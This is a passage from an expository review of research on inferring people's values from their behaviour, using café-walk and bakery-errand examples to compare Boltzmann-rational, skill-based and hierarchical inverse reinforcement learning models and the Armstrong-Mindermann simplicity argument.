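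Assuming the Boltzmann rule for a person with some other bias often led to worse results than ignoring the behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because she didn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann rule would conclude that she valued the nearby reward nearly as much as the larger one. In many cases, knowing the type of bias clearly improved the results, even if the observer had its strength wrong.

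Chan and colleagues did not simulate skills or habits, so their results apply to hierarchical planning only by analogy. They suggest that even a rough model of a person's skills may be worth having. But a person's use of a skill is evidence about her values only if she chooses it for its results. If the walker follows her old route whatever she values, an observer can learn nothing about her values from those evenings, even with a perfect model of the habit.

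### People who are still learning

Someone may also take a detour because they haven't yet found the shorter route. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found that what an observer can infer from such a person's behaviour depends on how the person learns.

They first considered a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can find out what such a learner likes best by assuming that the last action the learner took in each state is the best one there. If a machine acts on this assumption, its total loss exceeds the learner's by at most a fixed amount.

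In general, a person's full reward function cannot be inferred from their choices. A diner who always orders soup may like everything on the menu equally or like nothing but soup. She loses nothing by ordering soup in either case, so she counts as a no-regret learner, and we could not tell which is true however many of her orders we observed.

The observer does better if the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule and her estimates of her own rewards become accurate over time. The observer can then calculate the differences in value between actions from how often she takes each one. If she takes three actions 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time at β = 1, the first is worth ln 2 = 0.69 more than the second, and the second ln 3 = 1.10 more than the third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a limit on the observer's error for this method. If the person's estimates improve quickly enough, the average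 error shrinks towards zero. The observer has to know β, and the person must try every action at least once. The limit is weak for actions she rarely takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar guarantees for predicting her best action and her exact choice probabilities, but have not proved them.

A settled habit fits neither kind of learning. Each time the walker goes round the park out of habit instead of down the lane, she loses 1.8, and this loss doesn't shrink from one evening to the next. A machine that copied her last route would lose about as much as she does for as long as she kept the habit.

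## Telling a subgoal or a skill from a value

An observer who allows for skills no longer has to assume that people like every detour they take. But if the observer can attribute any skill at all to people, skills can explain everything they do, without any reference to their values. For example, the observer could attribute a man's weekly visits to his mother to a well-practised routine for visiting her.

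### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this objection in its most general form. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and they ask whether that is enough to recover R. Their argument has five steps:

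1. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner always leads from the one to the other. A planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy regardless will do.
2. The observer therefore needs a further principle for choosing among pairs. The natural candidate is simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
3. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy.
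4. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.
5. A pair that people would find reasonable contains information that the policy lacks, so it is more complex than the absurd ones.

The fourth step rests on three pairs, each of which takes only a few instructions to build from the policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and has a routine for everything |
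| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the rest | Loves every single thing they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the rest | Hates everything they do and always picks the worst |

A simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit in its description. If the reasonable pair is 20 bits longer than an absurd one, the prior makes it about a million times less probable. Observing more behaviour can't change these odds, since both pairs predict the same behaviour.

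The fifth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable account of someone's biases has to include many exact quantities, such as how much more an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. They add that cultures and individuals disagree about what is rational. In these arguments, "reasonable" means "in line with human judgements about rationality". If the observer instead wants the process that produces the behaviour, the shortest description of the policy may well contain that process.

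But another of their results does not depend on the fifth step. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true pair and have the planner reverse it back, the new pair produces the same behaviour and is only a few instructions longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if the prior also penalises long computations.

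They conclude that the observer must make assumptions about the planner or the values, and that no observation can supply those assumptions. The observer in Cundy and Filan's taxi experiment assumed that the driver wanted to deliver the passenger. This was true in all of the roughly 48 million combinations of reward function and option set that it considered.

### One walk, two explanations

A woman walks to work. The direct route takes 6 minutes and has four turns. Another route takes 8 minutes and passes a café, where she never buys anything. She takes the café route on 73 percent of mornings.

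She may value the café, perhaps for the smell of coffee. Suppose passing it is worth 3 minutes of walking to her, and finding her way takes no effort. Then the direct route is worth −6 and the café route −8 + 3 = −5.

Or she may have a practised route that happens to pass the café. Suppose she doesn't care about the café and finds each decision about where to go as unpleasant as a minute's walk. The direct way takes four decisions, so it is worth −6 − 4 = −10. The practised route takes only the decision to start it, so it is worth −8 − 1 = −9.

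Under both explanations the café route is better by 1, and at β = 1 the Boltzmann rule gives it a probability of 0.73. The two explanations fit equally well every morning, so watching more mornings won't show which is right.

### Skills that earn their place

The observer could assume that people acquire skills to save effort, and theories of how people divide a task into subgoals could supply this prior. People should then practise a detour where the direct route is hard to work out. If the direct route had only one turn, it would be worth −7 to a woman who doesn't care about the café, and she would take the practised route on only 12 percent of mornings. A woman who values the café would still pass it on 73 percent. Each detour past the café when the direct route is this easy therefore multiplies the odds that she values it by about six.

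In its general form, this approach treats apparent irrationality as the best use of limited thinking in the environments where the human mind evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to carry out, and they object that it equates human goals with the goals of evolution. The café observer can manage with a weaker assumption, that a skill usually saved the person effort when she learned it. But if the city opened an easy short cut last year, a habit she formed before then will look like a liking for cafés, unless the observer knows what the streets were like when she learned her route.

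### Changing the circumstances

A change in her surroundings or skills can make the explanations predict different behaviour. The table gives the probability that she passes the café after each change, with β = 1 throughout.

| Change | If she values the café | If she has a practised route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| The café closes down | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Roadworks block her usual streets, leaving an unfamiliar way past the café (8 minutes, four turns) | 0.73 | 0.12 |
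| She learns the direct way by heart | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Her office moves, and both ways are unfamiliar (6 and 8 minutes, four turns each) | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| A friend offers her a bicycle for a simple 3-minute path that avoids the café | 0.12 | 0.007 |

Someone who values the café will find a new way to it, and will stop making the detour when it is gone. Someone who is only following a practised route will keep making the detour after the café is gone, and won't find a new way to it. Teaching her the direct way is a good test because it leaves the café and the streets as they were. Five mornings of observation would typically give odds of about 150 to 1 for the value if she has it, and about 60 to 1 for the skill if she doesn't. The observer should wait until she knows the new way well because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress, the choices of someone who is still learning may not be close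 to their best.

Moving the goal works less well if part of the old skill remains useful. If she knows the way to the café by heart and has to work out only two turns beyond it, the café's probability under the skill explanation is 0.27 instead of 0.12. The taxi driver is a harder case because she goes by way of her workplace wherever the trip begins. Changing the start as well as the destination is safer.

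The offer of a bicycle is informative mainly if she refuses it. She would probably accept under either explanation, while a refusal favours the value by about 18 to 1. However, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, point out that people also refuse proposals that are too hard to evaluate. In their model, the probability of acceptance depends on the gain minus a penalty that grows with how far the proposal departs from the present situation:

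P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − penalty)))

Here κ plays the role of β. The woman would gain 5 from the bicycle if she has a practised route, but only 2 if she values the café. With κ = 1 and a penalty of 5, she would refuse half the time in the first case and 95 percent of the time in the second, so a refusal would favour the value explanation by only about 2 to 1. Letting her try the bicycle for a week would lower the penalty.

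Zhu and colleagues also proved that a person would probably refuse the proposals that reveal most about this penalty. With the settings in their illustration, the most revealing proposal has about a 17 percent chance of being accepted. An assistant that suggests only what people are likely to accept therefore learns less about why they refuse. They tested their method only on simulated users.

These tests don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because their observer already knows how every test would turn out. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that combining several environments narrows down the reward function, and Rawat and Rust cite one that an inferred reward function can carry over to new environments if the old ones differ enough. The first proof assumes a particular model of planning. An observer who doesn't know how a person plans can explain any result by assuming the person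 has another skill. For example, a woman who finds a new way to the café during the roadworks may already have known two routes.

The tests are useful because the observer's prior makes an explanation less probable with each extra skill it requires. If the observer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that she has a ready-made route past the café for any given situation, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has one for each of three independent surprises, as the skill explanation requires.

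### Pauses, gaze and what people say

How long someone takes can show where they made a decision. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), people took longest over choices where the fitted model predicted indifference. Suppose a new traffic light adds a minute to the café route, so that the two routes are now equally good under both explanations. A woman who weighs the café at the corner where the routes split should slow down there, while one with a practised route should hesitate at her front door and walk straight past the corner. Without the traffic light, a brisk pace at the corner would be weak evidence of a practised route, because someone who strongly likes the café would also decide quickly.

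People already use thinking time to infer one another's goals. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), observers' confidence that an actor was pursuing the easier of two goals rose from 0.69 to 0.86 when the actor thought briefly, and to 0.75 when the actor thought for longer.

Gaze is harder to interpret. People planning a route look at subgoals as well as goals, so a woman who glances at the café may like it or may only be using it to tell where to turn left. A look back after the turn, when the café can no longer guide her, would be better evidence that she likes it.

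The observer can also ask the woman why she went that way. If she values the café, she should mention it, and if she was following a practised route, she should say that this is just the way she goes. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values vary with trivial details such as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. The players who collected coloured spheres also misjudged what had guided their choices. People's answers are useful evidence, but the observer needs a model of the errors in them.

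Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. If she wants money, she has worked out the odds from the cards and expects to win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has studied his behaviour and expects him to win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know what the processes in her brain represent, and so whether she was calculating from the cards or reading Bob. A signal that she has reached a subgoal would not be enough, because pseudo-reward can produce that signal even when the subgoal has no value outside the skill.

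### Consistent detours in a warehouse

People infer subgoals from detours, and they do so predictably. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016) showed 29 people the paths of workers in an imaginary warehouse with nine items. Each job had a destination and one or more lists of one to three items. On each trip, the worker had to fetch everything on one of the lists and could pick up other items only if doing so added no steps. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and inferred how many lists there were and what was on them.

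In the researchers' model, a worker heads for each item on the list in turn and then for the destination, choosing moves by the Boltzmann rule with β = 6. Each move carries a penalty of 2, so a sideways step that the worker has to undo adds a penalty of 4. That makes it about 26 billion times less likely than a step towards the current subgoal, so a detour is almost conclusive evidence that the worker had something to fetch.

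The model's prior also favours explaining many paths by the same list. If seven paths have been assigned to one list, the prior probability that the eighth comes from a new list is about 1 in 470.

The model's probabilities for the lists correlated at r = 0.973 with the share of people who chose each one. The nearest rival, an otherwise identical model that interpreted each path separately, reached 0.644. So people look for consistency across paths. In one job, every path included item 5 along with other items. People and the model both identified item 5 as the only item on the list, because the paths kept taking detours to reach it. In another job, the paths had no detours, but people and the model still identified the two lists, because the same items appeared too often for coincidence.

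This reasoning is sound in the warehouse because the rules guarantee that a detour has a purpose. Cundy and Filan note that the subgoals there are part of the task, whereas the driver in their own paper adds subgoals only to simplify planning. The café walker detours as consistently as a worker fetching item 5, so the warehouse model would put the café on her list.

Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that fetched items it had inferred, and workers did almost as well with it as with a helper that knew the lists. A helper that reasoned the same way about the café might bring the woman a coffee, which wouldn't help her if the café is only a landmark to her. The high correlation shows that the model captures how people judge when they know that detours have a purpose, but not that such judgements would be right about private shortcuts. Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the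 model doesn't account for how efficient one set of subgoals is compared with another, which an observer would need to know to tell whether a shortcut saves effort.

### Means that become ends

Even good tests assume that the person has either a skill or a value, but a skill can turn into a value. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that this happens all the time. His examples include a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker, and a workman who can't do a slipshod job even though careful work now costs him money.

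The sailor's longing for the sea looks like a value. It outlasts its original reward, and it grows when he is away from the sea, where nothing would trigger a habit. Allport's animal evidence is less clear. Rats trained on a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after learning an easy short one, but that could just as well be habit.

The psychologist William McDougall objected that if means become ends, perfected skills such as walking and dressing should motivate people more and more, and they usually don't. Allport replied that a skill motivates people while it is unfinished. For example, people learning to drive want to drive, but once they are experienced they want to get somewhere. Art and science are never finished, so they can motivate a person for life. On this account, a route the woman mastered long ago is unlikely to have become an end in itself, though Allport allows that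 some people simply love walks.

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose four conditions under which an activity and its goal fuse: the two are paired repeatedly, the activity is tied to that goal alone, the two seem similar, and the goal is reached immediately. Repetition also builds habits, so a long history of walking past the café makes both fusion and habit more plausible. The right explanation may also change over the years, so an old test may no longer apply.

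In a ritual, people value the actions themselves. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed people an animated character that jumped and slid from side to side. When the scene contained balls and boxes, all 26 viewers said that the character was sorting the balls. When the same movements took place in an empty space, 50 of 102 said that the movements were the goal. Most of those who gave only this explanation (36 of 43) expected the pattern to continue, while 24 of the 26 who saw the boxes expected the character to break the pattern so as to sort the last ball correctly.

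Schachner and Carey explain that people turn to this reading only when no outside goal fits, because any movement would fit some goal of making that movement, and each such goal therefore starts with a low probability. The same reasoning counts against the absurd pair in which a person loves everything they do.

Someone who warms the teapot as part of a skill should skip the step when the pot is already hot, while someone performing a ritual should warm it anyway. A person acting from habit might also warm it, but would probably stop once someone pointed out that the pot was hot. The observer's reward function must also be able to represent a ritual. If a step matters only because of the steps before it, a reward for single states or actions can't represent its value unless the state includes a record of those steps.

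The woman may have chosen her practised route partly for pleasure. Let v be the value of passing the café and t the effort of one decision. The café route is better than the direct way by −2 + v + 3t, and her taking it on 73 percent of mornings requires v + 3t = 3. Under the value explanation v is 3, and under the skill explanation it is 0, but anything in between fits as well. Once she knows the direct way by heart, the difference is −2 + v. If she then passes the café on 38 percent of mornings, v is 1.5 and t is 0.5. So the test can measure how much pleasure and saved effort each contribute, if the observer knows β.

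Her choices may still understate the pleasure. *Our shifting motivations*, a British Psychological Society article, describes research by Woolley and Fishbach in which most people chose a dull, better-paid task over an enjoyable one. But among people the researchers had nudged towards one task or the other, those with the dull task regretted it more. So what the woman chooses before she leaves home may differ from what she would want once she is on her way.

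### Is there a fact of the matter?

There may be no fact about whether a person has a skill or a value. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two theories that agree on every possible observation. No data can change their relative probability, and either works equally well for making predictions. One might draw the same conclusion about a skill and a value if they would lead to the same behaviour in every possible circumstance. In psychology, *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (Schwartz and Wrzesniewski, 2019) criticises the traditional sharp distinction between means and ends.

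The café explanations predict different behaviour when the café closes or when the woman learns a new way. Only artificial pairs, such as the one with every reward reversed, predict the same behaviour in every circumstance. Even then, what happens inside the person may differ, as it does for Alice depending on whether she calculates from the cards or reads Bob. The choice between explanations also matters to an assistant, even if it doesn't affect prediction, because an assistant that accepted the reversed rewards would work against everything the person wants.

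Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Agreement doesn't prove those assumptions true, but an assistant meant to serve people has good reason to start from them. Those assumptions also immediately rule out the reversed pair.

A smaller uncertainty remains where a means is turning into an end, or where someone enjoys an activity more than their choices suggest. An assistant can sometimes help without resolving this uncertainty. Suppose it teaches the woman the direct way and leaves the choice to her. She can keep walking past the café if it matters to her, and if it doesn't, she gains the equivalent of 2 minutes each morning she takes the direct way.

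## One reward for the person or a separate reward for each skill

Every Saturday a woman fetches her bicycle from a shed, rides to a cash machine, and rides on to a bakery that takes only cash. An observer can explain these three stages in two ways. She may have three rewards, for reaching the shed, the cash machine and the bakery in turn. Or she may have a single reward function, in which she wants bread and dislikes spending time, and three skills that help her get the bread.

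Researchers have built both kinds of explanation into methods for learning from demonstrations. They have mostly tested these methods by how well a program imitates the demonstrator or performs the task afterwards. A method can pass such tests even if the rewards it infers aren't things the demonstrator values.

### A reward for each stage

Methods that give each stage its own reward are usually called hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) explains that they are appealing because a single reward function for a complex task may be difficult or even impossible to find. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) counts models with several hidden intentions or subgoals among the most notable recent advances in IRL.

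Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, developed a method of this kind that works as follows:

1. A subgoal is a single state g. Reaching it brings a reward C, and every other state brings 0.
2. Each observed action belongs to one subgoal. In one version of the method, nearby states tend to share a subgoal. In the other, actions close together in time do. The number of subgoals is open.
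3. The person chooses each action by a Boltzmann rule that looks only at the current subgoal.
4. The algorithm starts from some grouping of the states or actions and keeps trying to split and merge groups.
5. To predict what the person would do in a new state, it works out which group the state probably belongs to and averages over that group's likely subgoals.

The fourth step depends on how well one subgoal can explain two groups at once. For groups A and B, the algorithm computes

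L(A and B together) / [ L(A) × L(B) ]

where L is the probability of a group's actions, averaged over all possible subgoals. Suppose there are ten equally likely subgoals, and only the cash machine could explain either group, giving each group's actions a probability of 0.5. Then L(A) and L(B) are both 0.05, L for the two together is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the ratio is 10, which favours merging them. If the two groups pointed to different subgoals, the ratio would be 0.

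In the third step, the method rescales the Q-values so that the best action in each state scores 1 and the worst scores 0. At β = 3, the best action is then always about 20 times as likely as the worst. Šošić and colleagues rescale the values because, under the ordinary Boltzmann rule, a larger C would make the person look more careful even though the task had not changed. After the rescaling, however, C has no effect on the predictions, so the method can find where a subgoal is but not how much the person cares about it.

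### Why this suits imitation

Separate rewards make it easy to copy behaviour that changes from stage to stage. In one task, the researchers guided a robot arm by hand past several markers and back to its starting point. Standard IRL fails completely on such loops because, if the reward depends only on the arm's position, the arm does best by staying at the position with the highest reward. The subgoal method reproduced the loop. On eight recordings from the arm, its average error in locating the current subgoal was also more than 70 percent smaller than an earlier method's. The researchers had marked the correct subgoals themselves by dividing up the recordings, so this experiment measured agreement with their reading of the movements.

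Šošić and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated demonstrator with no subgoals, who took the best action 90 percent of the time in random decision problems with 100 states and rewards scattered among them. The method imitated this demonstrator better than standard IRL did, even when many states carried rewards. It inferred subgoals anyway, because they are a flexible way to describe a policy. With a separate subgoal for every state, the model can reproduce any optimal policy, so a good fit isn't evidence that the demonstrator had subgoals.

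*HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) handles tasks whose stages must come in a fixed order. It treats points where the type of motion changes in the same way across demonstrations as subgoals. It then adds flags to the state to record which subgoals have been reached, and uses standard IRL to learn a reward that depends on both the flags and the position. The same position can therefore be rewarded in one stage but not in the next.

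The researchers tested the staged reward on simulated parallel parking with five demonstrations. After 1,250 practice attempts, a program that learned from the staged reward parked successfully 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one that used standard IRL. When the researchers hid the car's speed from the learner, the figures after 2,000 attempts were 86 percent and less than 10 percent. But in a maze with only one open path, which they built as a counterexample, the staged reward slowed learning by 60 percent.

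The true reward in the parking task was 1 for a parked car and 0 for anything else. The method's subgoals, positioning the car and turning it the right way before reversing, were only means to parking it. Krishnan and colleagues present the staged rewards as a guide for the learner. But their method would also treat a habit as a subgoal, since a driver who always passes her workplace changes direction at the same point in every demonstration.

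Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019), in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a separate reward for each option in a known set. They look for rewards under which no small change to an option's policy, or to when it stops, would improve the result. In one test, a car with a weak engine had to gather speed in a valley before it could climb a hill. The researchers supplied one option for gathering speed and another for driving to the top. With noise-free demonstrations, a learner using the inferred rewards found the best policy in a single round of computation. The task itself rewarded only reaching the top, so a reward for gathering speed is useful to a learner but is not evidence of what the driver wanted.

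To compare their rewards with those of other methods in a grid of four rooms, Hwang and colleagues merged them into one:

R(s, a) = Σ over options o of [ P(o | s) × Rₒ(s, a) ]

Here P(o | s) is how often the agent picks option o in state s. The merged reward sped up learning when the goal moved to another cell in the same room, while a reward from maximum-entropy IRL did not. As an account of someone's values, though, the formula is odd because it gives a skill's reward more weight the more often the person uses that skill, so a habit counts for more just because it is frequent.

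### When the bakery starts taking cards

The Saturday errand shows what happens if an observer treats stage rewards as values. Suppose it takes 4 minutes to ride from the shed to the cash machine, 5 from the machine to the bakery, and 6 from the shed straight to the bakery. Each minute gives her a reward of −1, the bread gives her 20, and β is 1. At the shed, she chooses whether to ride to the machine or the bakery first.

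With one reward function and three skills, going to the machine first is worth 20 − 4 − 5 = 11. If she goes to the bakery first, she has to ride to the machine and back, so that order is worth 20 − 6 − 5 − 5 = 4, which is 7 less.

Under the three-reward explanation, she is in the second stage and wants only to reach the machine. Riding straight there is worth C − 4, and going by way of the bakery is worth C − 6 − 5 = C − 11. The difference is again 7, so the two explanations fit this choice equally well on every Saturday the observer watches.

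Then the bakery starts taking cards. To a woman who wants bread, the direct ride is now worth 20 − 6 = 14, and the ride via the machine is worth 11. The card reader makes no difference to the woman with three rewards, because she still wants to reach the machine.

| Probability that she rides to the machine first | Three rewards | One reward, three skills |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery takes only cash | 0.999 | 0.999 |
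| The bakery takes cards | 0.999 | 0.047 |

An assistant that planned her Saturdays from the three rewards would keep sending her to the machine. It would also have no sound way to decide how long a detour to allow, because the reward C cancelled out of the calculation and her behaviour fits C = 1 as well as C = 1,000. If the observer set C to 20, to match the bread, the assistant would accept a detour of up to 20 minutes to a machine she no longer needs. Flags for completed stages would make this worse, because the bakery would carry no reward until she had been to the machine.

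The single reward function gives the right answer only if the observer knows that the bakery takes cards and the state includes whether she is carrying cash. The function can also represent more than one goal. If she enjoys meeting a neighbour at the machine, it can give that place a value of its own. As with the woman who walks past the café, the observer can't tell from the cash-only Saturdays whether she does, and has to wait for a change such as the card reader.

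If she keeps riding to the machine after the change, it may be because she has practised the whole errand as one long skill and never thinks of the direct road. A single reward function combined with that skill would then predict the same rides as the three separate rewards, but an assistant using the single reward function would suggest going straight to the bakery.

People's wants sometimes change from one stage to the next, and this is the best argument for separate rewards. A shopper may be hungry when she passes a café at noon but not when she passes it an hour later. Šošić and colleagues point out that when a rational, fully informed person acts differently in the same state, either her reward has changed or her decision depends on something missing from the state. An observer who can add hunger to the state can keep using one reward function, but if hunger can't be measured, separate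 rewards may work better, at least for prediction.

### One reward and a planner that varies

Cundy and Filan's taxi driver has one reward function, and all the structure lies in her skills. Kim and colleagues also keep one reward function for the pedestrians and drivers they studied, but the structure in their planner is how far ahead a person looks. Their method has three parts:

1. It trains several policies on the same reward function. Each adds up the rewards over its own number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 for pedestrians) and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond.
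2. Alongside the policies, it trains a program to tell people's actions from the policies' actions. The reward function is part of this program, and it changes until the policies trained on it are hard to tell from people.
3. With the reward function and the policies now fixed, it learns how much weight each policy should get in each state.

The predicted probability of an action is the weighted average

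P(a | s) = Σ over depths h of [ P(h | s) × P(a | s, h) ]

For example, suppose a two-step planner would walk on with probability 0.3 and a ten-step planner with probability 0.7. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, a person walks on with probability 0.38. Swapping the weights raises the probability to 0.62. The person can therefore behave differently without any change in what they value.

The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's, on episodes held back from the training.

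| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL method | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Weights vary with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

The model with varying depth predicted best among those that learn a reward, but direct imitation did better. An observer whose only aim was prediction would not need to infer values.

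The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at an average of 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. When the researchers reran either method from a different random start, the correlation between runs was 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. Switching methods therefore changed the inferred rewards only slightly more than rerunning the same method did.

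This agreement is partly a result of the design. The method learns the reward function with every depth weighted equally and fits the state-dependent weights afterwards, so those weights can improve the predictions but can't change the values. The agreement also doesn't show that the values are right, because both methods assume flat planning. If that assumption distorts the rewards, it may distort both sets of rewards in the same way.

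Still, the inferred reward differed from what people did most often. Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrians' situations into ten kinds by where they were on the road and how close the cars were. The reward was higher for walking on than for standing still in all ten, although people stood still more often in six. A method that puts the structure in the planner can represent someone who wants to cross but waits.

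An observer can also record the structure instead of guessing it. In *SPLASH!* (2025), people demonstrate a task by choosing among predefined skills such as "attack" and "defend" instead of steering directly, and the method learns a reward function from a ranking of their demonstrations. Because the skills are recorded, the observer doesn't have to consider every way of dividing the behaviour into skills. This works only where a designer has defined the skills beforehand, so it can't be applied to a woman riding her bicycle, whose skills nobody has defined.

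### Programs and grouped recordings

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) infer a short computer program from one to three demonstrations. The program takes a scene and returns a goal, any subgoals in order, and any constraints, such as keeping a mug upright. A model that handles both images and text proposes candidate programs. A planner then scores each one by how sensible the demonstration would have been for someone with those goals and constraints, and the model uses the scores to propose better candidates.

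The scoring compares the demonstrated plan with others that would have met the same aim. It follows the principle, stated by Zandonati and colleagues, that a detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been best. This works well for the errand. While the bakery takes only cash, every good plan for getting bread includes a visit to the cash machine, so the visit doesn't show that she wants to go there. The goal "get bread" is then enough to explain her Saturdays, and once the card reader is in place, that goal leads straight to the bakery. But like the model of the warehouse workers, this method would wrongly count the café on the habitual walk as a subgoal, because its planner allows for some carelessness but contains none of the demonstrator's practised routes.

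The researchers knew the true aim of every demonstration, so they could test whether the method recovered it. On four sorting and tidying tasks with a real robot arm, the method found the right program for three after a single demonstration, but for none without the planner's scores. Its plans achieved the aim in 42 percent of new scenes after one demonstration and in 57 percent after three. This tests inferred aims much better than most imitation experiments do. However, the subgoals were part of the tasks, as they were in the imaginary warehouse, and no demonstrator had a habit that could mislead the method.

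Subgoals can also help an agent that infers no values. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) gave a language model tasks in the presentation program Google Slides, some of them with a recording of the steps a user had taken. One version of the recording was a flat list, and another grouped the same steps under named subgoals, such as "Select title element". They then checked whether the finished slides met the criteria for the task.

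On 43 vaguely worded tasks, the agent succeeded at 33 without a recording (76.7 percent), 37 with the flat list (86.0 percent) and 39 with the grouped list (90.7 percent). The improvement from no recording to the grouped list was statistically significant (p = 0.034). The grouped list did better than the flat one on two tasks and worse on none, a split that would arise by chance half the time. The agent had completed both of those tasks without any recording, so the flat list had caused it to fail, and the grouping mostly corrected this. On 42 precisely worded tasks, neither kind of recording made a clear difference overall.

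Two of the precise tasks resemble the errand after the bakery starts taking cards. Their recordings contained positions or colours that didn't match those the task required. The agent succeeded every time without a recording and failed every time with one, whether or not the steps were grouped.
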